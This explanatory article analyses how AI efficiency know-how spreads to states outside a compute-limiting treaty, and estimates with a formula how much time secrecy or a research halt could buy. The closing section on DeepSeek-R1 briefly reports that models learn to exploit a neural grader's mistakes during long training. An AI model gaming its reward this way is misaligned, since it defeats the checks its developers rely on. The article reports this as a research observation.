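# Restricting the spread of efficiency-improving AI know-how to states outside an agreement

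## What efficiency know-how is and how it reaches other states

In artificial intelligence, efficiency know-how means the methods that let an AI system reach a given capability with less computing power. One such method, for example a network architecture, a training recipe or a way of cleaning data, is called an insight. These methods matter to any international agreement that tries to prevent dangerous AI by limiting computing power, because a state outside the agreement (a non-party) can make up for scarce chips with better methods. Some proposals therefore try to restrict the methods as well as the chips. The parties hope to lengthen the lag, which is the time between when they can build a given capability and when a non-party can.

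### Why a limit on computing power weakens

AI capability comes largely from three inputs: computing power (or "compute"), data and algorithms. Compute is the easiest to count. Researchers measure training compute in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and the size of a cluster in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same capacity. Compute also predicts results well. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the "scaling laws" that relate a model's performance to its inputs, and notes that more compute also lets researchers run more experiments on algorithmic ideas. But a scaling law holds for a given architecture and algorithm, and a better algorithm can achieve higher performance with the same FLOP.

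Efficiency gains weaken a treaty that sets fixed compute limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, contains a draft of such a treaty. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP, and confines clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) to monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² FLOP in a little over four years, and training it would no longer require approval. They point out that if the trend continued further, consumer computers would become dangerous.

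*Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It also requires the European Commission to amend this threshold when necessary, and lists "algorithmic improvements" as one reason to do so.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better efficiency, which includes cheaper chips as well as better algorithms. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that every actor gets more performance from the money it already spends. In an open race, the performance effect keeps the biggest spenders ahead, at least until performance hits some ceiling, because whatever helps the followers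 helps them too. Under an agreement, parties that have promised not to train above a threshold give up much of the performance effect, while a non-party benefits from both. Each insight that reaches the non-party then reduces the parties' lead, which they no longer extend by training more capable models.

Some insights save more compute than others. The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed for the same performance. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write this gain as a function of scale. If the old method needs C FLOP, the new one needs C/f(C), where f(C) is the gain. For most of the methods they tested, f stays roughly constant, but for a few it is scale-dependent, rising with the size of the training run.

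The main example is the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, which replaced an older type of network called the LSTM. The transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9 at a loss of 3.4, where loss is the error that training reduces. The gain rose to 29 at a lower loss of 2.5, and extrapolating the fitted curves to the compute levels of 2017 gives about 77. None of the models in these experiments had more than 29 million parameters, so the estimate of 77 depends on the same trend continuing at larger scales.

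If they do continue, a non-party with few chips gets less out of the transformer than a rich developer does, and chip controls reduce the value of know-how that has already leaked. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise treats algorithmic progress to date as mostly biased toward large scales. It also sets out an extreme model in which better algorithms raise capability only if there is enough training compute to exploit them.

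### Three kinds of know-how

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, sorts insights by the stage of a model's life at which they apply.

Pretraining is the long initial stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. One insight about this stage is how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues published a rule in 2020 that favoured a larger model, but Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, a result known as "Chinchilla" scaling.

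Post-training is the work developers do on the base model that pretraining produces. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer.

Inference means running the finished model. One way to make it more efficient is quantisation, which stores the model's parameters as less precise numbers, so the model takes up less memory and can run on a smaller cluster.

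The RAND definition is broader than efficiency, since it includes anything that materially improves an AI system's performance or deployability. The difference is smaller than it looks, because a method that gets better answers out of a given model also lets a smaller model do a job that used to need a larger one, which saves compute.

A cap on training compute mainly limits pretraining, so developers can still improve models through post-training and inference methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that these methods are often cheap and simple enough for a small team or even one person to strengthen a publicly available base model without training a new one. Some developers make such models available by releasing open weights, which means anyone can download the model's trained parameters. Pilz and colleagues call this kind of release irreversible.

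### Know-how and model weights

Most thinking about AI security began with model weights, which are comparatively easy to guard. An earlier RAND study defines weights as all the learnable parameters that a model derives from training. In practice they amount to one very large file, which a developer can keep on its servers and off laptops. RAND expects this precaution even at a fairly modest standard of security.

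Know-how is spread across code on researchers' machines, internal documents, chat threads and people's heads. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) estimated that the weights of a frontier model take up roughly 2 terabytes, while a useful share of a month's best secrets takes up roughly 1 kilobyte, or one longish paragraph of text. (He describes the ratio as around a million, but his own figures give two billion.) Dean also assumed that about 1,000 employees of a leading company had broad access to its insights and could probably reproduce them from memory. These are a forecaster's assumptions and nobody has measured them, but even if the secrets were a thousand times larger than he assumed, they would fit in an email attachment.

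Someone who steals a model's weights can run it at once, but has only that model. A stolen insight yields nothing until the thief applies chips, data and capable engineers to it, but it then improves every model they go on to train. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine an adversary who had learned the core of RLHF before its publication. That adversary would have had no usable system on the first day, but would have had an advantage in each generation of models from then on.

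Their real-world example is DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks after training on, by public accounts, a tenth of the compute and budget. The budget claim is weak because DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million covers only the final training run, not the research before it, and analysts put the company's total hardware spending well above $500 million. The compute claim is the relevant one here, and it fits the idea that know-how can partly substitute for chips.

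Guarding a model's weights also protects some of the know-how, because anyone who holds the weights can work out some of the methods used to make the model. A developer who publishes the weights therefore publishes part of the know-how as well.

### What makes an insight easy or hard to keep

The RAND study lists six properties of an insight, including these four. Size is the amount of information someone has to convey, from a few words to a whole engineering system. Access is the number of people who need the insight to do their jobs. Medium is where the insight is held, whether in source code, documents, slides, weights or memory. Observability is how much an outsider can infer from the system's behaviour. A subtle training trick may leave no trace, but anyone who used a reasoning model could see that it worked through a problem at length before answering.

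An insight's size, access, medium and observability determine how easily it leaks, and its transferability and shelf life determine whether the leak matters. An insight transfers well if it works on other models, chips and tasks. Its shelf life ends when a better method replaces it or somebody else discovers it. Shelf life is the hard limit on a policy of restriction, because even perfect secrecy becomes useless once a non-party's own researchers find the same thing.

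The Chinchilla result would have been especially hard to keep secret. It says that the model and the amount of training text should grow together as the training budget grows, which is easy to remember and repeat. Everyone who plans a training run has to know it. Outsiders can also work out the ratio if the developer or a careful analyst reveals a model's size and the amount of text used to train it. The result applies to language models in general, whoever builds them.

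Keeping the correction secret, though, might have worked for a fair while. The 2020 rule stood in print for two years before the correction appeared, even in a field that was publishing freely. The correction fits in a sentence but took extensive experiments to find, and later work traced the original error partly to experiments on models that were too small. A non-party without the correction, and without the chips for large experiments, could have gone on wasting compute for some time, though Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from switching to the corrected rule below tenfold across much of the range of compute in current use.

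A complete training pipeline is nearly the opposite. It may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too much for anyone to memorize, so a thief has to get into the repository and transfer a file, which gives the defender a chance to detect the theft. Outsiders see almost nothing of the pipeline. It is also hard to use elsewhere, because much of the code is suited to one company's chips and in-house software, and running it takes tacit knowledge, which is skill that written descriptions do not fully convey (such as knowing which oddities in a month-long run are harmless). A stolen copy becomes outdated as the company rewrites the code. The pipeline's main weakness is that a great many engineers need access to it every day.

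Real insights do not fit neatly into one category. A training recipe usually exists simultaneously as code, as an internal document and in the memory of the people who wrote it, which is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues choose not to match particular defences to particular types of insight. A pipeline also consists largely of ideas about what worked that can each be stated in one sentence, and an engineer who leaves without any code still remembers many of them.

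The RAND team, which drew on a workshop and follow-up talks with 20 experts, saw no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. The transformer's central mechanism, for example, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

### Five routes to a non-party

Know-how can reach a state outside the agreement in five ways:

- Developers publish it, in papers, code or open weights.
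- People carry it when they change jobs, travel or talk to colleagues. (US law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, a "deemed export".)
- Spies, hackers and bribed insiders steal it.
- Engineers copy it from deployed models, by studying how they behave or by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.
- The non-party's own researchers find it for themselves, which is rediscovery.

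Secrecy can limit spread through the first four routes but not through rediscovery, which may not require many chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in the open-weight models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated that half of them could have emerged under a cap of 8 H100 chips.

### Withholding know-how and halting research

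The parties to an agreement can restrict know-how either by continuing their research and keeping the results from everyone else, or by stopping the research that produces those results. Barnett and Scher (2025), in the research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list securing algorithmic secrets and discouraging work on algorithmic progress as separate problems.

Someone can want secrecy without wanting a halt. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner complains that AI companies compare their security with that of "random tech startups" when they should compare it with that of national defence projects. He wants them to guard their algorithmic secrets because he expects foreign espionage to intensify along with the race toward superintelligence.

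Scher and colleagues want the research itself to stop, or at least the part of it that leads toward superintelligence. They reason that capability grows through both compute and algorithms, so a treaty that limits only compute would still let capability grow through better algorithms. Secrecy does not solve this problem, because a method that no outsider knows still lowers the compute that a party would need to break the agreement, and inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters inside the parties' own borders. Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden jumps than about the steady trend. By the estimate they cite, the transformer alone was worth about two years of ordinary progress, and another such jump might come with little warning. An approach to AI outside deep learning might need far less compute.

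Whether the parties halt research or continue it in secret also affects how much can leak. If they continue, their unpublished findings accumulate every year, and a single successful spy could steal more. If they halt, the findings stop accumulating, but the insights that companies have already made and not published still need guarding, and non-parties remain free to do their own research.

Parties could adopt both policies, but each makes the other harder to carry out. To confirm a halt, inspectors have to interview researchers and learn what they are working on, which good secrecy is meant to prevent. Barnett and Scher leave open whether strong security at AI projects might do harm by making them less transparent to other countries.

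## How much time withheld know-how could buy

The parties gain time against a non-party whether they halt their research or conceal it. A simple formula gives a rough estimate of how much.

Suppose that a model with some dangerous capability takes R FLOP to train with today's best methods, and that the non-party can put C FLOP into a training run. Better methods divide the requirement by g every year, and new chips multiply the non-party's compute by h every year. After t years the non-party needs R/gᵗ and has C × hᵗ. It can build the model once the two are equal, which happens when (g × h)ᵗ = R/C. Taking logarithms gives the waiting time T:

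T = ln(R/C) / (ln g + ln h)

A non-party with a hundredth of the compute it needs has R/C = 100. This example uses g = 3, the rate that Scher and colleagues assume, and h = 1.5. A constant budget buys roughly this h on an open market, since Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power available per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years. If every new method leaks immediately, T is 4.61 / (1.10 + 0.41), or about 3.1 years.

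Suppose the non-party learns every method a year late. Today it has only last year's methods, so it needs 3R instead of R, and T rises to about 3.8 years. The one-year delay adds only about nine months because the non-party makes up the threefold shortage while its position improves 4.5-fold a year. Methods still arrive at the usual rate, only late, and supply a factor of 3, while new chips supply the other 1.5. In general, a delay of d years adds d × ln g / (ln g + ln h) years to T, which equals d only if the non-party's compute does not grow.

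Cutting the non-party off adds much more time. If it knows today's methods but learns nothing further from abroad, and its own research cuts the requirement by a factor of only 1.5 a year, T is about 5.7 years, 2.6 years longer than under a full leak.

| Years until the non-party has the capability (R/C = 100) | g = 3, h = 1.5 | g = 6, h = 1.5 | g = 3, h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every method leaks at once | 3.1 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
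| Every method leaks after one year | 3.8 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| No leaks, own research gives 1.5 a year | 5.7 | 5.7 | 11.4 |

Delaying the know-how sets a non-party back only once, so it gains the same nine months however much compute the non-party has. Cutting the know-how off slows the non-party every year afterwards, so the time gained grows with the compute shortage. The gain is 1.3 years for a state with a tenth of the compute it needs and 3.9 years for a state with a thousandth.

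With g = 6, a one-year delay gains about ten months, and a full cut-off seems to gain 3.6 years. The second figure is probably too high, because it keeps the factor for the non-party's researchers at 1.5 a year while everyone else has sped up. If their pace instead stays in the same proportion to the parties' pace as before (on a logarithmic scale), their factor is about 1.9, T is 4.3 years, and the cut-off gains 2.2 years.

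The factor of 1.5 is an assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it. At g = 3, a complete cut-off costs a non-party 1.1 years if its own research gives a factor of 2 a year, and 4.8 years if its research gives a factor of 1.2.

In the table's last column, chip controls hold the non-party's compute flat. Cutting it off from know-how then adds 7.2 years of delay instead of 2.6, since it can no longer make up for poor methods with more chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, which drafted the treaty, concedes that algorithmic progress outside the agreement could cancel the coalition's advantage in compute, but expects this to take a compute-poor state "many years of research". That is consistent with the formula if the state gets neither new chips nor foreign methods. If it gets both, it needs about three years to overcome a hundredfold shortage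 of compute. Scher and colleagues themselves guess that if only the United States and China stopped, without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up with them in a couple of years. With g = 3 and h = 1.5, that implies a shortage of about twentyfold.

All of this treats compute as the only obstacle, and some dangerous models may need little of it. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of the figure for the language model GPT-3 in the same year. They think similar tools could matter for biological weapons. Where C already exceeds R, there is no need to wait for better methods, so the formula does not apply.

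### How fast the compute requirement falls

Nobody knows g well. To estimate it, researchers need each model's training compute, its release date and some measure of its capability. Developers often don't disclose training compute, and most capability tests become too easy within a year or two.

The usual starting point is a 2024 analysis by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues of hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year (usually rounded to 3), and they put the total gain over the period at about 22,000-fold. The estimate covers only past progress and leaves out post-training. It may also be too high even for that period. Parker Whitfill has argued that the developers with the most compute also tended to have the most efficient models, which makes the effects of compute and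 efficiency hard to separate, and that correcting for this could reduce the estimated progress by about an order of magnitude.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoided the problem of short-lived tests by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability and difficulty. They assumed that a model's capability equals k × ln F + b, where F is its training compute, k is the return on extra compute, and b is the quality of its methods and data. They estimated an average k of 0.168 by comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, because models in the same generation share a training recipe. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

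Everything here depends on k, which is estimated from a dozen models. The first two generations of Llama imply a g of 5 and 4, but Llama 3.1 implies 20. The researchers are suspicious of that last figure but found no strong reason to drop it. Their full range is 1 to 50. In the worked example, if everything leaks, a non-party still waits 11.4 years with a g of 1 and 1.1 years with a g of 50. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best methods for their compute, instead of the most capable models, they got a central estimate of 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

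A non-party trying to reproduce what others have already built may benefit from an even faster rate. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks only at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level on a widely used capability index, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. The median slope was a 16-fold fall per year in the compute needed, and an average weighted by the author's judgment of each level was about 60-fold. The author's forecast for the following year was more cautious, at 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. At 20-fold, the non-party in the example waits only 1.4 years if everything leaks.

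That method records how little compute somebody needed to reach a score, whatever the reason. In the discussion under the full text of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the author pointed to three capability levels with slopes of 16- to 26-fold. A reader found it plausible that the compute needed to reach a benchmark score was falling that fast, but still thought the slopes overstated algorithmic progress. Developers tune newer models to do well on the tests, and distillation can also raise a small model's scores. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reports that DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the fall in the cost of running models, about threefold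 a year, to companies distilling ever better frontier models into small ones. An agreement that stopped the training of better frontier models would also stop the supply of better teachers, so the catch-up rate of 2023 to 2025 would probably not last.

The Epoch AI essay is also the most recent attempt to weigh these estimates together. The error bars in the studies it surveys run from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300 a year. Its author's best guess, with post-training included, is about 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and he warns that the answer might change from day to day. One of his comparisons depends less on statistics. The model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which works out to a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

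A planner can therefore treat g = 3 as a low to middling figure and 6 to 10 as quite possible. The choice barely affects the value of a one-year delay, which rises only from nine months at g = 3 to eleven at g = 60. But it greatly affects the value of a complete cut-off and the time the parties have if secrecy fails.

### Gains that depend on scale

The formula also assumes that a better method raises every developer's efficiency by the same factor. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption while trying to identify which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain.

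They first ran ablation experiments, which remove or replace one component of a system to measure its effect. They swapped modern components of a 3.6-million-parameter transformer for older ones and recorded how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from rescaling the network's internal values before each processing step instead of after. A better optimizer (the rule that adjusts the parameters during training) gave a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44. The choice of learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the adjustments are as training proceeds, made less than a 5% difference.

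The gains also overlapped, so removing one part at a time exaggerates what each part contributed. Multiplying the separate factors, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but the complete modern transformer beat the LSTM by a factor of only 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare removing a single part to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because nothing else in the car suits the engine.

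Some methods were too hard to test on such small models, so the estimates for those came from other papers. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, contributed a factor of 2, better data a factor of 3, and better ways of splitting text into units a factor of 1.6. Multiplied by the gains from the methods that were tested, these give a total of about 76, so somebody training at small scale had access to less than a 100-fold gain rather than the supposed 22,000-fold.

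To look for the rest, they trained transformers and LSTMs over a range of sizes and measured how fast each improved with compute. Part of the loss is irreducible, because text is never fully predictable. With C as training compute in FLOP, the reducible part fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for the transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM. To match a transformer trained with C FLOP, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The transformer's advantage thus grows as C^0.39, or by a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in compute. A transformer with four of its components reverted to early designs scaled almost as well as the modern one, with an exponent of −0.089, which suggests that the benefit of most later refinements does not depend on scale.

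Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. At that scale, the change from the LSTM to an early transformer contributes a factor of 352. The Chinchilla correction, which rebalanced model size and training text, contributes 3.7, and everything else in the reconstruction 2.6. The product is about 3,360, or a factor of 2.1 a year. Because these factors multiply, their shares are naturally measured on a logarithmic scale, where the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The 22,000 figure is still 6.5 times the reconstructed gain. Data, untested inventions or errors in the extrapolation might explain the gap.

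A compute-poor non-party gains less from a leak than the average rates suggest, and the exponents give a rough idea of how much less. If a new insight scaled like the transformer, a state with a hundredth of the parties' compute would get about a sixth of their gain from it, so an insight that cut the parties' compute sixfold would save that state almost nothing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, using figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach study, compares a developer who kept pace with the growth in compute after 2017 with one who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months for the first and every 13 months (g = 1.9) for the second. At the slower rate, the non-party in the worked example waits 4.4 years under a full leak, instead of 3.1, and a complete cut-off adds only 1.3 years, assuming its own research still gives g = 1.5.

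Even 1.9 may overstate an outside state's prospects, because nearly all of the gain at that fixed scale comes from the transformer, which every state already has. Gundlach and colleagues show that measured progress also depends on the baseline, since the efficiency of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers seems to grow by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers throughout. A state that already uses transformers cannot count on the historical rate unless it also obtains more chips or somebody finds a comparable invention. Forethought infers that a hard cap on training compute would hold up better than the threefold yearly fall implies, and that this weakens the case for banning research.

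By contrast, a non-party with ten times the compute of another state gets 2.4 times the benefit from a transformer-like insight, so average rates may understate what a leak gives it. The parties therefore have most reason to guard scale-dependent insights from the states that chip controls have failed to restrain, even though this would delay those states by fewer years because they have a smaller compute shortage to overcome. Those states may also find such insights sooner on their own. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team surveyed past advances and found that the largest took a lot of compute to develop and validate.

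Not every method favours states with more compute. Forethought cites a paper which claims that filtering training data helps at small scale but does harm once there is enough compute. If so, a leaked filtering method would mainly help the state with less compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared the effect of changing models, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, with the effect of changing data, from OpenWebText, a small web collection from 2019, to UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and more carefully filtered. A naive reading of the result is that better data produced most of the progress of the pretraining era. If that is even partly right, Gundlach and colleagues, who ran no experiments on data, may have missed much of what a small developer could use. UltraFineWeb is already public, so no agreement could withhold it now.

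The case for scale dependence still rests on models of at most 29 million parameters, and the final experiments ran for only three days on eight older-generation chips. Epoch AI criticizes the earlier version for extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by varying the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way. With the curves pinned to the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain throughout, but a treaty threshold should not be based on an estimate that can vary seventyfold.

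There are other reasons for caution. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The gain credited to Chinchilla assumes that developers had been following the older, mistaken rule, which is unclear for many models. The study also stops at 2023, before reasoning models, which by one estimate it cites were equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Forethought suspects that the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models also works poorly on small models, but acknowledges that there is no conclusive evidence. Epoch AI points out that capabilities have lately improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale dependence.

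On the other hand, mixture-of-experts designs look more scale-dependent than the study allowed for. Forethought cites one paper that puts their gain at 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and another that puts it at 20-fold at 10²⁰. The estimates differ in size, but in both the gain is still rising with scale. Overall, a state with few chips probably gets less out of a leak than g = 3 implies, but nobody can yet say how much less.

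### The leaders' own gains

The analysis so far assumes that the parties' AI capabilities stay fixed while the non-party catches up. In an open race, the performance effect would improve the parties' capabilities too. Pilz and colleagues adapted that effect and the access effect from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), where Tucker and colleagues had applied them to data instead of compute.

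The formula shows how the leader's own progress affects the lag. Suppose the leader has 100 times the follower's compute, both use the same methods, and both add chips at the same rate. With g = 3 and h = 1.5, the follower reaches every capability 3.1 years after the leader. By the time the follower matches the leader's present model, the leader has one that would take 100 times as much compute to train with the same methods. If shared methods improve faster, with g = 6, the lag shrinks to 2.1 years even though the compute ratio is the same. In practice, leaders have lengthened the lag by spending more on compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind notable models grew about fourfold a year, far more than the 1.5-fold growth assumed here for the follower.

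Pilz and colleagues see practical value in staying ahead, because a leader with a stronger model could, for example, find and repair software vulnerabilities before others exploit them with weaker models. They doubt that this works everywhere, since a better protein model may not yield a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker one. They also note that smaller developers can catch up once leaders reach a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, which left the leaders little room to improve.

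A halt creates such a ceiling by law. The parties' best model stops improving, so T becomes the time until the non-party matches it. After that, the parties have no stronger model to defend themselves with.

If the parties cap compute but keep improving their methods in secret, then at g = 3 their capability within the cap grows as if their compute tripled every year. A non-party that gets none of these methods improves by a factor of 1.5 a year from its own research and 1.5 from new chips, or 2.25 in total, so it falls further behind. If all the methods leak, it improves by a factor of 4.5 a year, but the gap narrows only by the factor of 1.5 that comes from its chips, so a hundredfold gap takes 11.4 years to close. The non-party still reaches the dangerous capability after 3.1 years, as before, and every method the parties find brings them closer to that capability too.

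## What a state outside the agreement can work out for itself

The worked example assumed that a non-party cut off from foreign methods would still reduce its compute requirement by a factor of 1.5 a year through its own research. Nobody has measured that rate. The history of recent models gives some idea of what it depends on, starting with how much computing power researchers need to invent new methods.

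### The computing power behind past inventions

Barnett used the developers' technical reports to list the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, along with the paper that introduced each one. He included the reports on two earlier Llama models and DeepSeek-V2, which the newer models build on. For each paper, he then added up the FLOP used to train every model, including those trained only for comparison, and separately recorded the speed of the hardware. The transformer's inventors, for example, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, which together have less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100.

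About half of the 36 innovations needed no more than eight H100s or, in total, about 10²¹ FLOP, roughly the compute used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Barnett infers that American chip export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because those states already have enough hardware for this kind of work.

The computing requirements for innovations are rising, however. Among innovations that used a significant number of operations, the FLOP per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year and the hardware capacity grew 2.1-fold. Computing power per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year. All eight 2024 innovations in Barnett's catalogue took more than 10²¹ FLOP, and seven took more than 6 × 10²². The half of the innovations that fits under the cap is therefore mostly older work, which any state can already read.

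At 40% of their peak speed, eight H100s would need about a year to perform 10²³ FLOP, a typical figure for the 2024 innovations. A thousand H100s would need three days. Barnett projects that by 2028 the median innovation will take about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP if the trends continue. Chip controls could then slow rediscovery, but only in states they keep well below a thousand chips.

Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no operations to develop, because they are faster ways to compute the same result and a few steps are enough to check them. Several still required a lot of hardware. Developing one method for spreading a model over many chips used the equivalent of about 480 H100s. A state without such a cluster could hardly develop the method but would also have little use for it.

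Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers reported in the paper introducing each innovation. He left out failed attempts, the earlier work each paper builds on, everything in post-training, and unpublished work at closed companies, so the true totals are higher, perhaps much higher. But most of these researchers had no pressing reason to save compute, so they might have been able to make the same inventions with less.

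### Finding the ideas that work at scale

The catalogue also lists only ideas that worked, and a non-party does not know in advance which ideas will work. Somebody has to run large experiments to find out, because small ones can mislead. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an interview in which Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two senior Google researchers, said that many ideas do well in small experiments and then scale poorly. Conversely, Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable changes show only part of their benefit in small models.

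A made-up example illustrates why this matters for secrecy. Suppose a small test uses 10²⁰ FLOP and one idea in ten passes it, while a large test uses 10²² FLOP and one in ten of the remaining ideas passes that. Finding one method that works then takes 100 small tests and 10 large ones, or 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about nine tenths of it for the large tests. A state that has heard which idea works needs only one large test and saves more than 90% of the compute. A list of the ideas that failed would save it almost as much.

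It is hard to say how much this search would slow a capable non-party. Barnett suggests that researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments, abandon unpromising ones sooner and look for methods that suit small budgets. DeepSeek may be an example. Barnett catalogued 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3, of which DeepSeek developed only five and took the other twelve from others' published work. But all five of its own date from 2024, and only one of the other twelve is that recent. That one is multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several pieces of text at once. Researchers at Meta published it in April 2024, and DeepSeek had its own version in a finished model by December.

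Barnett warns that developers cite their own work more readily than other people's, which inflates DeepSeek's share. A count of innovations also doesn't measure how much compute each one saved, so it can't confirm or refute the factor of 1.5. Still, DeepSeek seems to have built on public methods that no agreement can now withdraw, and to have added to them largely through its own work.

### From o1 to R1

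The best-documented case of a rival reproducing a secret method began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributed o1's improvement to large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the successful ones are reinforced. This training improved the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. Its graphs showed accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rising smoothly with both more of this training and more time to think. OpenAI also published chains of thought for several difficult problems.

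It kept the rest secret, including the training algorithm, the way it scored answers and the data. It also hid the raw chains of thought from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

Outsiders still learned a good deal. *o1 a technical primer* cites the computer scientist Sasha Rush's observation that readers could reconstruct much of the method from the announcement alone. The primer infers that o1 has learned to search over possible solutions within its own chain of thought, which was the simplest approach available, rather than running a separate search program. By November 2024 DeepSeek had a preview of its own reasoning model. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, the model's accuracy on AIME problems rose from 21% when it wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) to 66.7%, better than the version of o1 then on sale, when it wrote more than 100,000.

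DeepSeek released the finished model, R1, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's announcement. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, compared with the 74.4% that OpenAI had reported for o1 in September. On a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and o1 scored 77.3%. In *On DeepSeek's r1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz judged R1's output still "a notch below o1".

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they trained it. They began with an experimental version, R1-Zero, which they built from the base model of DeepSeek-V3. They gave it problems with checkable solutions, mainly in mathematics and programming, and rewarded it only for reaching the correct answer and for using the required format. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and an algorithm called GRPO compared each answer with the rest of the group:

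Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and Aᵢ is its "advantage". Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The older algorithm, PPO, uses a second model, usually about as large as the first, to help judge answers. GRPO saves memory and computation by doing without this second model, so it is itself a piece of efficiency know-how. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

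OpenAI had revealed the general approach and shown that results kept improving with more compute. DeepSeek had to find a reward that worked, an affordable algorithm and a way to run the whole process on a very large model. Guo and colleagues avoided using a neural network to grade answers to reasoning problems because they had observed that models learn to exploit the grader's mistakes during long training runs. They also concluded that starting from human-written solutions may limit a model, since people often leave out the steps where they check and reconsider.

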